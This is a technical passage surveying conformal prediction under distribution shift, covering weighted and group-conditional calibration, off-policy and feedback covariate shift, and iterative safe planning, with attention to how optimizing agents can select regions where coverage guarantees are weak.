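Cauchois and colleagues tested image classifiers on new test sets that other researchers built by carefully repeating the original procedures. Standard conformal prediction covered 88% of cases instead of 95% on the new version of CIFAR-10, and 80% instead of 90% on the new ImageNet. The robust method gave higher coverage on both, with sets that were not much larger. In an experiment on nine regression datasets, they assumed a divergence of 0.01. Average coverage stayed above the target on five datasets where the actual divergence was between 0.02 and 3.65. Real shifts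 often reduce coverage less than the worst case would, but this gives little assurance if an optimizer is searching for the worst case.

Cauchois and colleagues call choosing the right level of robustness, ρ, a "longstanding problem". They search the calibration data for large regions where the model does badly and set ρ high enough to cover them, a procedure they describe as a heuristic. It assumes that future shifts will resemble differences already present in the data.

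### When outcomes change too

Weighted conformal prediction fails if the distribution of outcomes given inputs changes. Suppose a new group of patients has the same records as the old one, but the forecast errors are twice as large. Every weight equals 1, so reweighting does nothing. If the errors are normal, a 95% interval now covers 67% of outcomes. The correct weights would also be multiplied by the ratio of the new to the old probability of each outcome given the input, which cannot be estimated from inputs alone.

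Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, made this precise for label prediction, where the aim is to cover each true label at the target rate. For example, a model may easily recognize a disease in one group of patients, B, but rate it as very unlikely in another group, A. The old data and the new patients' records can be identical whether nobody in A has the disease or everybody does, so a method without new diagnoses must treat both cases alike.

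Suppose A makes up 10% of new patients, and another 10% are patients in B who have the disease. Then half of all cases in the second world are in A. To cover 90% of cases, a method must include the disease in the prediction sets of at least 80% of patients in A. In the first world, all of these inclusions are useless. The argument resembles the impossibility proof of 2012, but the undetectable region in that proof shrinks as the data grow, while A holds a tenth of new patients and stays undetected even with unlimited records without diagnoses.

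Labelled data from the new setting solve the problem. For K classes, Han and colleagues proved that finding every class's threshold to within ε takes on the order of ε⁻²·log K labels per class, and that no method with a fixed number of labels per class can do better. Their method's guarantee must hold for all classes at once with 95% confidence. At a 90% target and K = 60, the method needs 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total, before every threshold is finite. With 99 labels per class, its sets were still 2.9 times as large as those from ordinary calibration, which used the same labels but lacks the joint guarantee. If the labels come from a random stream, rare classes increase the number needed. In a simulation with 345 classes, where some classes were ten times as common as others, about 31,000 labels still left 59% of the thresholds infinite.

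In their experiments, calibrating each class separately on the old data helped under one shift but not another, and nothing in the old data alone indicated which result to expect. When a model that recognizes human actions moved to a dataset recorded with different sensors, average coverage fell to 50.1% against a target of 90%, and the worst class was never covered. Calibrating by class made no real difference (49.4%). On corrupted images from CIFAR-100, the same step raised coverage of the worst class from 39% to 67%.

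Some restrictions on the shift make new labels unnecessary. Under label shift, for example, the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, so calibrating each class separately on old data remains valid. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas with the weighted method for this case.

### Which of these conditions data can check

One can check an estimated ratio by comparing the reweighted calibration inputs with inputs from the new setting. If the ratio is right, the two should have similar distributions. This check works for large regions but fails where calibration cases are rare. It also requires new inputs, which an agent may be able to collect only by entering the new setting. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) emphasizes that the standard theory treats the new distribution as fixed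 in advance. An agent that learns from the calibration data violates this assumption, because it changes the distribution in response to those data.

Checking that outcomes still depend on inputs in the same way requires outcomes from the new setting. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives a two-sample diagnostic for this assumption. Like tests of smoothness, such a test can reveal a violation but can't rule one out where observations are few. Past data also can't give an upper limit on Γ or ρ for a future shift.

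Users can make covariate shift more plausible by recording more about each case. If a patient's record includes the severity of the illness, a change in the mix of mild and severe cases becomes a change in inputs, which weights can correct. If severity is missing, the same change looks like a change in outcomes given inputs. But each added input can increase the χ² divergence between the old and new inputs, never reduce it, and makes the ratio harder to estimate. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) says correct coverage requires that covariate shift hold and that the user know or closely approximate a high-dimensional ratio. For an agent in a complicated environment, meeting the first requirement makes the second harder to meet, since a record detailed enough for outcomes to depend on inputs in the same way everywhere may leave almost no old cases that resemble the new ones.

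## 2019–2026: finite input spaces and lists of groups fixed in advance

Weighting the calibration data requires knowing where the agent will go. A user can avoid this by dividing the inputs into groups and guaranteeing coverage in each one. If coverage is at least 95% in every group, it stays at least 95% for any new mixture of the groups, as long as cases within each group follow the same distribution as before. How hard this is depends on which groups the user chooses.

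### Why the groups have to be limited

The blunt solution for a doctor who wants 95% coverage in every group of at least 10% of patients was a 99.5% range for everybody. To see why this works, let δ be the minimum size of a group and calibrate for a miscoverage rate of αδ. For any group G with at least that share of patients,

αδ ≥ P(miss) ≥ P(miss and X ∈ G) ≥ δ · P(miss | X ∈ G).

Dividing by δ gives a miscoverage rate of at most α in G. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, αδ is 0.005.

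Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. Suppose outcomes are real numbers, no single input has positive probability, and a method protects every group of size δ under every distribution. Then its average length is at least the smallest value, over c between 0 and 1, of

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαδ).

Here L(1 − t) is the shortest average length that gives marginal coverage of 1 − t when the true distribution is known. The number c allows for methods that sometimes return the empty set, though doing so rarely helps. For normally distributed errors with the same spread everywhere, the minimum is at c = 1, and the doctor's intervals must be at least 43% longer than the best ordinary 95% intervals. For heavy-tailed errors (a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom), they must be 3.3 times as long.

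The reason is that protecting every large group of inputs also means protecting every large group defined by outcomes. If a method's sets hardly vary from one dataset to the next, we can take all the patients whose outcomes it misses and add others until the group holds 10% of patients. The method must cover at least 95% of this group, so it can miss at most 0.5% of all patients.

The guarantee applies to such a collection even though nobody could identify it from patients' records. The proof supposes that all cases come from a fixed list of a billion, itself drawn from the real distribution. A sample of 1,001 cases from this list contains a repeat at most 0.05% of the time, so the method behaves almost the same on the list as on the real distribution. Each input occurs only once on the list, so any collection of outcomes on it is also a collection of inputs, which the guarantee covers.

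A useful guarantee for groups therefore needs a restricted list of them.

### Calibrating each category separately

In 2003 Vovk and colleagues proposed Mondrian conformal prediction, named after the painter of rectangular grids. A rule g, chosen before calibration, assigns every case to one of K categories. To decide whether outcome y belongs in the set for input x, the method compares its score only with calibration scores from category g(x, y). The result is

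P(Y ∈ C(X) | g(X, Y) = k) ≥ 1 − α for every category k that can occur.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by fixing which cases fall into category k. Shuffling those cases among themselves leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the usual rank argument applies within the category. The proof assumes only exchangeability. If there are only K possible input values, making each one its own category gives a conditional guarantee at every input without any smoothness assumption.

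The categories can also be labels, as in Vovk's spam filter. A label with too few calibration cases then appears in every prediction set. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) gives the usual minimum as 19 calibration cases per label at α = 0.05, so a classifier with 1,000 labels would need at least 19,000 cases, spread evenly across the labels.

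Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, reduce this requirement by grouping labels with similar scores and calibrating each cluster as a whole. On four image datasets with up to 1,000 labels, this usually gave better coverage per label and smaller prediction sets than existing methods. But the rank argument then guarantees coverage for the cluster, and for an individual label only to the extent that its scores resemble those of the other labels in the cluster.

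Nineteen calibration cases are enough to make a category's prediction set finite, but its coverage remains uncertain. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) notes that realized coverage varies more between calibration sets when each class has few cases. With 19 independent cases and no ties, the threshold is the highest of their scores, and a category has a 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, chance of coverage below 90%. Among 1,000 such categories, the worst typically has coverage of only 68%.

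An agent that prefers situations with narrow prediction sets will unintentionally favour categories whose thresholds happen to be too low. The Mondrian guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it averages over calibration draws for a category chosen without looking at the calibration data. If a user collects 194 calibration cases in each of the 1,000 categories and uses each category's highest score as its threshold, then with 95% probability every category has at least 95% coverage, so the agent may choose among them after seeing the data.

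### How quickly the cells multiply

When several features define the categories, each combination of their values is a separate cell. The table gives the minimum total number of calibration cases needed for finite prediction sets in every cell at α = 0.05, assuming the user can collect exactly 19 cases in each.

| Yes-or-no features | Cells | Calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 608 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 19,456 |
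| 20 | 1 million | 20 million |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 20 billion |

At one outcome per second, 20 billion cases would take about 650 years. If cases arrive at random, some cells fill up long before others. With ten features and equally common cells, it takes about 41,000 cases to have a 90% chance of at least 19 in every cell, roughly twice the minimum. Uneven frequencies make the total much larger, since collecting 19 cases in a cell that holds a share p of all cases takes about 19/p cases in total.

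Counting each combination as a separate cell requires no assumption about how features affect the outcome, because it treats the combinations as unrelated. To reduce the number of cells, a user has to give up protection for some combinations or assume that combinations resemble each other.

### Overlapping groups of limited complexity

A patient can belong to several groups of interest, such as people under 25 and people with diabetes. Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for every sufficiently large group that contains the new input, then use the largest threshold. With a slight correction to the error rate, the guarantee holds for every listed group that contains at least a share δ of inputs, whatever groups are on the list.

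The usefulness of the sets depends on the list's VC dimension, a measure of its complexity. The sets are close to the best ones of the same form if this dimension is much smaller than δn/(ln n)², where n is the number of calibration cases. The method can do no better than the blunt solution if the dimension is at least 2n + 2 for almost every choice of inputs and the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data.

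For groups formed by balls in d dimensions, the VC dimension is d + 1. With ten inputs and δ = 0.1, the resulting shift in the effective error rate is, up to an unspecified constant, at most 0.38 with 100,000 calibration cases and 0.05 with 10 million. Both case counts are far below the 10¹² needed under smoothness, but the guarantee is also weaker. In ten dimensions, a cube that contains 10% of evenly spread cases covers 79% of the range of every input, so patients in the same group may have little in common. Finding the largest threshold may also take too much computation, and Barber and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm as an open question.

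### A family of reweightings

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, describe groups as a special case of covariate shift. Restricting attention to a group multiplies the probability of inputs inside it by a constant and that of all others by zero. Their method protects a whole family of such reweightings, consisting of all non-negative combinations f(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + … + β_dφ_d(x) of d functions chosen in advance. For a candidate outcome y at a new input x, it works as follows:

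1. Calculate the score s(x, y) and add the new case, with this score, to the calibration data.
2. Fit a threshold function g from the same family (now allowing negative values) by quantile regression. A score above g costs 1 − α times the difference, and a score below it costs α times the difference.
3. Include y in the prediction set if s(x, y) ≤ g(x).

At the best fit, moving g slightly in the direction of any f in the family cannot lower the total loss. Apart from ties, the f-weighted share of scores above g must therefore equal α. When the new case is given its true outcome, it is exchangeable with the others, so its f-weighted miscoverage rate is also α. Handling ties conservatively gives coverage of at least 1 − α under every reweighting in the family, for any sample size. Weighted conformal prediction gives the same guarantee for one known density ratio, whereas this method gives it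 for the whole family, so the user doesn't need to know which reweighting will apply.

For a list of groups, each φ is 1 inside a group and 0 outside. With continuous scores, coverage in group G is then at most

1 − α + (number of groups)/((n + 1)·P(G)),

so the method is not very wasteful when groups are few and large. If d reaches n + 1, however, the regression can fit every score exactly and the method returns all outcomes. Including the new case in the fit matters in practice. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, ordinary quantile regression fell noticeably short of 90% coverage when d was 5% to 10% of n, but their method did not.

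A family of functions can have far fewer dimensions than there are separate cells. With 30 yes-or-no features, a constant and one function per feature give a family of 31 dimensions. This is enough to guarantee coverage for every group defined by a single feature, such as smokers or non-smokers. With 10,000 calibration cases and continuous scores, a group that contains 10% of patients has between 95% and 98.1% coverage.

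But the guarantee is much weaker for combinations of features. Suppose that all 1.1 billion combinations are equally common, and pair each one with its exact opposite. If the sets always miss the outcome for both combinations in 5% of the pairs and never miss it elsewhere, every single-feature group has exactly 5% miscoverage, because each pair contributes one combination to "yes" and one to "no". The guarantee can therefore hold even if the sets always miss the outcome for more than 50 million combinations, and an agent that searches over combinations could settle on one of them.

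Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*, note that K overlapping groups can divide the inputs into as many as 2^K cells. They minimize the average squared coverage error over these cells. For group coverage, the error shrinks at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. Their method can also use groups whose membership is unknown when the prediction is made. Because the method controls an average, rare cells can still have large errors. If the average squared error is 0.0001, coverage in a cell with 1% of inputs can be 10 percentage points off target.

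*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to overlapping groups defined by inputs and outcomes together. The leading term in its error bound is proportional to √(number of groups/n), divided by the group's share of cases, so small groups again need the most data.

All these methods require the user to choose the family before seeing how the agent behaves. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that the user must then know precisely which shifts to expect in practice, and that the stronger guarantee may make prediction sets less useful. For families too rich for an exact guarantee, Gibbs and colleagues penalize complicated threshold functions. Coverage can then fall below the target, but the method estimates by how much for any given reweighting. This estimate is useful for checking a proposed policy if the user can write down how the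 policy will change the inputs.

### Controlling most neighbourhoods

Instead of choosing a short list of groups, a user can accept failures in a few members of a long one. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, draw a neighbourhood f at random and consider its miscoverage rate m(f), averaged over the inputs in it. Their guarantee is

(E[m(f)^k])^(1/k) ≤ α,

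where the average is over both neighbourhoods and data. (The exact theorem uses an estimate of each neighbourhood's size.) With k = 1 this only controls the average rate. Larger values of k penalize high rates more heavily, and as k grows the condition approaches m(f) ≤ α for every neighbourhood. It also limits how many neighbourhoods can be bad, since

P(m(f) ≥ ε) ≤ (α/ε)^k.

In Lee and Ren's example, where α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, at most 25% of neighbourhoods can have a miscoverage rate of 20% or more for k = 2, and at most 12.5% for k = 3.

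For k = 2, the method divides the calibration data into pairs and draws a random neighbourhood for each pair. If both cases lie in the neighbourhood, the chance that the sets miss both outcomes is m(f)², because the cases are independent. Double misses therefore give information about the square of the miscoverage rate even though no input repeats. The method picks the smallest threshold at which double misses are rare enough, after a correction for sample size.

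The number of calibration cases needed rises steeply with k, as Lee and Ren acknowledge. If each neighbourhood holds 10% of inputs and α = 0.05, a rough calculation gives a minimum of 80,000 cases for k = 2 and 24 million for k = 3. Smoother neighbourhoods, which give distant cases a small weight instead of none, waste fewer pairs. Lee and Ren recommend these and consider k = 2 the most useful choice in practice.

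They illustrate the effect with one input between 0 and 10 and a target miscoverage rate of 20%. The noise is five times as large for inputs above 8. With a poor score, split conformal prediction failed for some inputs, probably those above 8. The new method lowered miscoverage for most inputs by widening the prediction sets. With a good score, the two methods gave similar sets.

If the model predicted the average outcome exactly, a single threshold would miss about 72% of outcomes above 8. Controlling the squared rate with very small neighbourhoods would reduce this to about 45%, still more than twice the target. In general, a share δ of neighbourhoods can all have a miscoverage rate as high as α/δ^(1/k). For α = 0.05 and δ = 1%, this limit is 50% at k = 2 and 23% at k = 3. An agent that seeks out this 1% gets much less protection than an ordinary user.

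In a second simulation with ten input variables and 2,000 calibration cases, the method controlled the neighbourhood rates tightly and the rates at individual inputs approximately. But the neighbourhoods were very broad. Each variable ranged from 0 to 5, and the bandwidths were 5, 10 and 15, so even a distant case usually kept much of its weight. The experiment therefore gives little information about failures in small regions.

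### When inputs seldom repeat

The cell count may be too pessimistic if most combinations of features almost never occur. Lee and Barber accounted for this in *Distribution-free inference for regression* with the effective support size M, the smallest number of input values that together hold nearly all the probability. They studied intervals for the average outcome at an input, with outcomes between 0 and 1. If 1 means harm and 0 means no harm, this average is the probability of harm.

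Their result depends on how M compares with n², the square of the sample size. If M is much larger than n², intervals valid under every distribution cannot become narrow, however regular the true distribution is. If M is much smaller than n², narrow intervals are possible, and the best achievable width is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). Achieving this width also requires a good initial model.

The square appears, as in the birthday problem, because n cases contain about n²/2 pairs. When two cases share an input, the product of the model's errors on them estimates the squared difference between the model's prediction and the true average for that input, because the random parts of the two outcomes are independent and cancel on average. Combining many such pairs shows how accurate the model is, even if most inputs have never occurred in the data.

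With 30 yes-or-no features whose combinations are equally common, M is about 1.1 billion, and n² reaches this value at about 33,000 cases. Ignoring constants, a width of 0.1 requires about 3.3 million cases, far fewer than the 20 billion needed for separate calibration. Those 3.3 million cases contain about 5,000 matching pairs.

However, the guarantee is much weaker. The interval only has to contain the average outcome, whereas a prediction set must contain the individual outcome. The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs, so at α = 0.05 the intervals may be wrong for 5% of them. Lee and Barber's method adds the same margin to the model's estimate everywhere, and the matching pairs do not show which inputs have the largest errors. The interval may therefore miss the true probability of harm when an agent picks the action with the lowest estimate, because of the optimizer's curse.

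### Variation inside a cell

A user can make continuous inputs finite by dividing them into bins, such as doses of 0–10 mg and 10–20 mg. Calibrating each bin separately gives an exact guarantee for that bin, as long as the boundaries do not depend on the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow the user to choose the boundaries using the model's training data. *CRPS-Optimal Binning for Univariate Conformal Regression* (2026), for instance, places boundaries where they make the predictions sharpest.

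The guarantee applies to a dose drawn at random from the bin, with the same distribution of doses as in calibration, not to a dose of exactly 10 mg. Suppose doses are evenly spread and the predictions in the first bin are wrong for every dose above 9.5 mg and right for the rest. Miscoverage in the bin is then 5%, but every patient who receives 10 mg gets a wrong prediction. If predicted benefit rises with dose, an optimizer will always choose the top of the bin.

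Narrower bins leave less room for this but need more data. Halving the width of every bin doubles the number of cells with one input and multiplies it by 1,024 with ten inputs. However narrow the bins are, coverage in a bin implies coverage at a single point only if outcomes vary smoothly inside the bin. Finite cells were supposed to replace that smoothness assumption.

### Text as a finite input space

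Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If their length is limited, the number of possible inputs is finite, so in principle each could have its own guarantee through separate calibration. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens and about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten.

Most of these sequences are meaningless, but the effective support is still too large. Even if only ten continuations were plausible after each token, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ plausible sequences of 100 tokens. Lee and Barber's threshold would then be 10⁵⁰ cases, and that threshold applies only to average outcomes.

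A user therefore has to put many sequences into one group, such as all commands that delete files. Calibration can provide a guarantee for this group under the mixture of commands that people or earlier agents issued. But a new agent writes its own commands, and may favour ones that were rare in that mixture and whose damage the model underestimates.

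## 2022–2025: calibration on data the agent itself produces

If an agent samples its commands at random, as language models normally do, a log can record the probability of each one. A new agent can then compute the probability that it would have issued the same command in the same situation. Dividing this probability by the logged one gives a density ratio. Both probabilities are known exactly, without a model of how the environment responds to commands.

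### Randomization as a basis for inference

Statisticians have long used known randomization in place of assumptions about the world. In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), Ronald Fisher described a test of a woman who said she could taste whether milk or tea had gone into the cup first. She gets eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to pick four cups from eight, so someone who can't taste the difference succeeds with probability 1/70, or about 1.4%. Because the experimenter randomizes the order, this calculation needs no assumptions about tea or tasting.

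Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson applied the idea to surveys in 1952. Suppose person i has income y_i and a known probability p_i of being included in a survey. Dividing each sampled income by its p_i and adding the results gives an unbiased estimate of the population's total income, because person i contributes y_i/p_i with probability p_i, and therefore y_i on average. This holds no matter how irregularly incomes vary.

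The same calculation works for actions. Let π₀ be the policy that produced a log, π a new policy, and ℓ(x, a) the average harm from action a in context x. The identity, as *Conformal Policy Control* gives it, is

E_π[ℓ(X, A)] = E_π₀[ (π(A | X) / π₀(A | X)) · ℓ(X, A) ].

This follows from writing the right-hand side as a sum over contexts and actions. Each term contains π₀(a | x) once as a probability and once as a divisor, so π₀(a | x) cancels. The frequency of each context is the same on both sides, so nobody needs to know it, as long as it does not change.

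Suppose an old agent deleted files in 2% of its actions, and a new one would delete files in 20%, whatever the context. A log of 10,000 of the old agent's actions contains 200 deletions, four of which destroyed something important. Each deletion gets a weight of 20%/2% = 10, so the estimated rate of such accidents under the new policy is 4 × 10/10,000 = 0.4%. The estimate is noisy, since one more or one fewer accident would change it by 0.1 percentage points. But it is right on average, even if the accidents all involve an unusual kind of file that no model would have flagged.

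*Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) lists three assumptions usually needed for such estimates. The recorded outcome must be the one that the recorded action produces, no hidden factor may influence both the action and the outcome, and every action must have had a positive probability in every context. The second assumption is a guess with doctors' records, but it holds by design when an agent picks its actions with a random number generator and the log includes everything that determined the probabilities. Anyone can check the third, called the overlap condition, by looking up the probabilities.

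The identity also extends to sequences of actions. The weight of a sequence is the product of the ratios at each step. The probabilities of each new context cancel, even if the agent's earlier actions influenced which contexts came up, because a context has the same probability under both policies given the same history. However, the product can become enormous as the ratios compound.

### Prediction sets for a new policy

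Weighted conformal prediction can give a range of plausible outcomes for a single case, which an average harm rate does not. It needs no modification if the agent has already chosen its action. The context and action together form the input, and the density ratio is exactly π(a | x)/π₀(a | x).

Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, wanted a range before the policy has drawn its action. A patient might ask, for instance, what to expect from a clinic that has a new way of choosing doses. Changing the policy then changes the distribution of outcomes given the context, so this is no longer covariate shift. Their method weights a calibration case with context x and outcome y by

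w(x, y) = Σ_a P(y | x, a)·π(a | x) / Σ_a P(y | x, a)·π₀(a | x),

which is how many times likelier the outcome is under the new policy. The weight of the new case depends on its unknown outcome, so the method tests each candidate outcome separately.

With exact weights, coverage is at least 1 − α. But the weights depend on P(y | x, a), the distribution of outcomes given context and action. The user has to estimate this distribution, so recorded action probabilities are not enough to compute the weights. Errors in the weights can reduce coverage by up to half their average absolute size, as in the bound by Lei and Candès.

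Taufiq and colleagues ran a simulation with four actions, 5,000 calibration cases and a 90% target. As the new policy moved away from the old one, coverage fell to 85% for ordinary conformal prediction and to 87% for intervals read directly from the estimated outcome model. The weighted method had 91% coverage at the largest shift, and its intervals were only 10% longer than with no shift. Another method, which used only ratios of action probabilities and gave every context the same interval, had 94% coverage, but its intervals were more than four times as long. On a web-search dataset, ignoring the change of policy raised coverage to 96%, so the error can go in either direction.

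### Feedback covariate shift

These guarantees do not cover a learning agent, because its policy depends on the calibration data. Data that make the agent's model overestimate an option's value also make the agent more likely to choose that option.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, studied this dependence in protein design. An engineer measures a property such as brightness for n protein sequences, trains a model on the results, and uses the model to propose a new sequence. Fannjiang and colleagues define feedback covariate shift by three steps:

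1. Draw n training cases independently, with inputs from a distribution P.
2. Let the resulting dataset D determine a new input distribution Q_D. The rule can be as complicated as the engineer likes, but it must ignore the order of the data.
3. Draw the new input from Q_D. Its outcome follows the same distribution given the input as before.

The correction adapts weighted conformal prediction. To test a candidate outcome y for the new sequence, add the new case with that outcome to the training data. Let D₍ᵢ₎ be the whole collection without case i. Case i then gets a weight proportional to

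Q_D₍ᵢ₎(x_i) / P(x_i).

The numerator is the probability that the algorithm would have designed x_i if it had trained on all the other cases. The original method uses a fixed Q(x_i) as the numerator, and the rest of the argument is the same. The candidate y is in the prediction set if its score is at most the (1−α)-quantile of the weighted scores. Coverage is at least 1 − α for any model and any number of cases, as long as Q_D never produces inputs that P can't.

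Such a weight is normally impossible to calculate because it depends on what would have happened with different data. In design problems, though, the engineer has the algorithm and can rerun it on different data. The algorithm in the experiments proposes sequence x with probability proportional to exp(λ·f(x)), where f(x) is the model's prediction and a larger λ means stronger optimization. If the algorithm instead improves a sequence step by step, the engineer can simulate it many times to estimate Q_D. P is often known as well, because laboratories commonly create their first sequences by mutating a natural protein at random.

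Rerunning the algorithm for every omitted case and every candidate outcome takes a lot of computation. With 96 training cases and 111 candidate values, it requires training 97 × 111 = 10,767 models. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression, 97 models are enough because the predictions change linearly with the candidate outcome. An engineer with plenty of data can avoid the repeated training by setting some data aside for calibration. The trained model does not depend on those cases, so ordinary weighted conformal prediction is valid for them.

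In their first experiment, Fannjiang and colleagues used published brightness measurements for all 8,192 combinations of two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. They ran 2,000 trials per setting, with 96 to 384 training cases. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. But with 96 or 192 training cases and the strongest optimization (λ = 6), many intervals were valid but gave the engineer no information, because they spanned the entire range of brightness in the dataset.

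The intervals were also useful for deciding how hard to optimize. For blue fluorescence, the chance that the whole interval lay above the brightness of one of the parent proteins rose as λ increased to 6. For red fluorescence, that chance fell once λ exceeded 2, even though the predicted brightness kept rising.

In the second experiment, a neural network trained on about 7.5 million sequences designed parts of a viral shell for use in gene therapy. With 10,000 separate calibration cases, coverage was very close to 90% at all seven values of λ. Almost no prediction sets were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were infinite at λ = 7. Both experiments allowed only designs that the training distribution could also produce, so they did not test the method on an algorithm that proposes designs outside that range.

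### From one round to many

Most optimizers repeat the loop many times. Bayesian optimization, for example, fits a probabilistic model to the data, tries the input with the highest expected benefit, adds the result to the data and starts again. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2022) changes the search to favor regions where conformal sets can have coverage of 1 − α. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian optimization, and smaller values keep the search closer to the data. In the paper's example, eight starting points lie in one corner of a square. The ordinary search jumps far from them, while the conformal version with α ≈ 0.35 stays nearby.

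In many of Stanton and colleagues' tests, coverage at the chosen inputs improved considerably and the search did not slow down. But they acknowledge that the coverage guarantee does not apply once the program collects its own data, because the cases are no longer independent draws from one distribution.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* closed this gap in the theory. Let f be the joint density of all cases in the order in which they occurred. If we know the cases but not their order, the probability that case i came last is

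(sum of f over all orders that end with i) / (sum of f over all orders).

This is the definition of conditional probability, so conformal prediction with these permutation weights is valid for any joint distribution that has a density. If the data are exchangeable, every order is equally likely, so the weights are equal.

For a learning agent, f is the product of the probability of each input the agent chose, given the cases before it, and the probability of each outcome, given its input. The outcome probabilities are the same in every order, so they cancel, leaving the distribution of the starting data and the agent's choice probabilities. A log of past choices does not contain all of these, because choice probabilities are also needed for orders of events that never happened. Computing them requires rerunning the learning algorithm on those orders.

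The number of possible orders grows factorially with the number of cases. With 32 starting cases and five chosen by the agent, one per round, there are about 10⁴³ orders. Because the starting cases are interchangeable, the sum can be reduced to about 52 million terms, but it grows to 5 × 10¹⁵ terms after ten rounds. The practical version therefore keeps only the choice probabilities from the last d rounds. For d = 2 and five rounds, this leaves 36 × 37 = 1,332 terms. The exact guarantee does not apply to weights computed this way.

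In a five-round protein-design experiment, the method with d = 2 kept coverage above the target in every round, while the correction for a single round fell short in the second, third and fourth. With a neural network and ten rounds, d = 3 and d = 4 both kept coverage at the target, but some intervals were infinite. Limiting how far the agent's choice probabilities could move made all intervals finite. The method also kept coverage at the target for 70 rounds of active learning, in which an agent asks for the outcomes its model is least sure about.

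Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, avoid the factorial sum in another way, by approximating the permutation weights. They make a table of the probability that each round's policy gives to each recorded action, then rescale the rows and columns in turn until every row and every column adds up to 1. The last row contains the approximate weights. The error was small in their tests.

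However, the rescaling shrinks large weights. If a fixed policy produced 100 cases with a density ratio of 1, and the new case has a ratio of 50, the exact weight of the new case is 50/150, or 33%, but the rescaled table gives 27%. This makes the method less cautious than it should be about an action that the new policy strongly favours.

### When the world reacts to the policy

Feedback covariate shift assumes that an agent changes which inputs arise but not the distribution of outcomes for a given input. This is reasonable for proteins, since a protein's brightness doesn't depend on who designed it. The assumption can fail when people react to the agent, as when a pedestrian walks differently because a self-driving car drives differently.

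Including the car's path in the input would make the pedestrian's reaction part of a fixed outcome distribution. But when a car follows one planned path, every other path has probability zero. Because of this lack of overlap, the old data have no weight under a new plan.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, replace overlap with a limit on how strongly the world reacts. If the car's controls change by at most some amount at each step, they assume that the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, strays from the earlier path by at most β times that amount. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps clear of a tube of radius r around the prediction. It updates the radius in episodes:

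1. Drive many times with the current plan, recording how far the pedestrian strays from the prediction on each run.
2. Take a high quantile q of these distances. With 1,000 runs, a 90% safety target and 95% confidence in the calibration, q is the 939th smallest.
3. Find a new plan that avoids a tube of radius at least q + β × (change in the plan).

The last step is circular because the required radius depends on the plan, which itself depends on the radius. The car can search for a radius that satisfies the condition. Or the engineer can assume that the plan changes by at most L per metre of change in the radius and set κ = βL. If κ is below 1 and q is no larger than the current radius r, the new radius is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a test with simulated drones, r was 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 m. After five episodes, the radius was about 1 m.

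The first plan must already be safe. If β is correct and a suitable plan exists, each later plan is safe at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. That confidence applies to each episode separately. The upper bound on the chance of at least one bad calibration grows by 5 percentage points per episode and reaches 100% after 20 episodes.

The extra margin made a large difference in a simulation with a pedestrian. When the car recalibrated after each episode without it, the tube almost never contained the pedestrian's path in early episodes. With the margin, coverage stayed at or above the 90% target while the radius shrank. The drone test is weaker evidence because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions, so no method had any.

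β is hard to determine. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for it from limits on how much each step can amplify a difference from the step before, but the result grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a difference in the pedestrian's position can grow by 10% per step, one of the sums in the formula is 1,164 after 50 steps, compared with 50 if differences do not grow. The researchers acknowledge that the formula can be far too cautious and suggest estimating β as the steepest reaction observed across plans for a range of radii. Under mild conditions, a result they cite shows that such an estimate is an upper bound on β with a stated confidence.

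But someone would have to try those plans before knowing that they are safe, and observe how the same pedestrian, in the same frame of mind, reacts to two different plans. That is possible in a simulator but not on a street. Reactions may also be disproportionate, since a slightly faster car can change whether a pedestrian at the kerb crosses or waits. The limit on β is an assumption that the world responds smoothly, and it cannot be logged as an action probability can.

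### Choosing a policy with the same estimates

The importance-weighting and conformal guarantees apply to a policy, or a rule for turning data into a policy, that somebody fixed before looking at the estimates, but in practice people want to use the estimates to choose one. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend computing intervals for several values of λ and picking an acceptable compromise, which for the viral shells meant 4 or 5. Their theorem covers each value of λ on its own, but not a value chosen after comparing the intervals.

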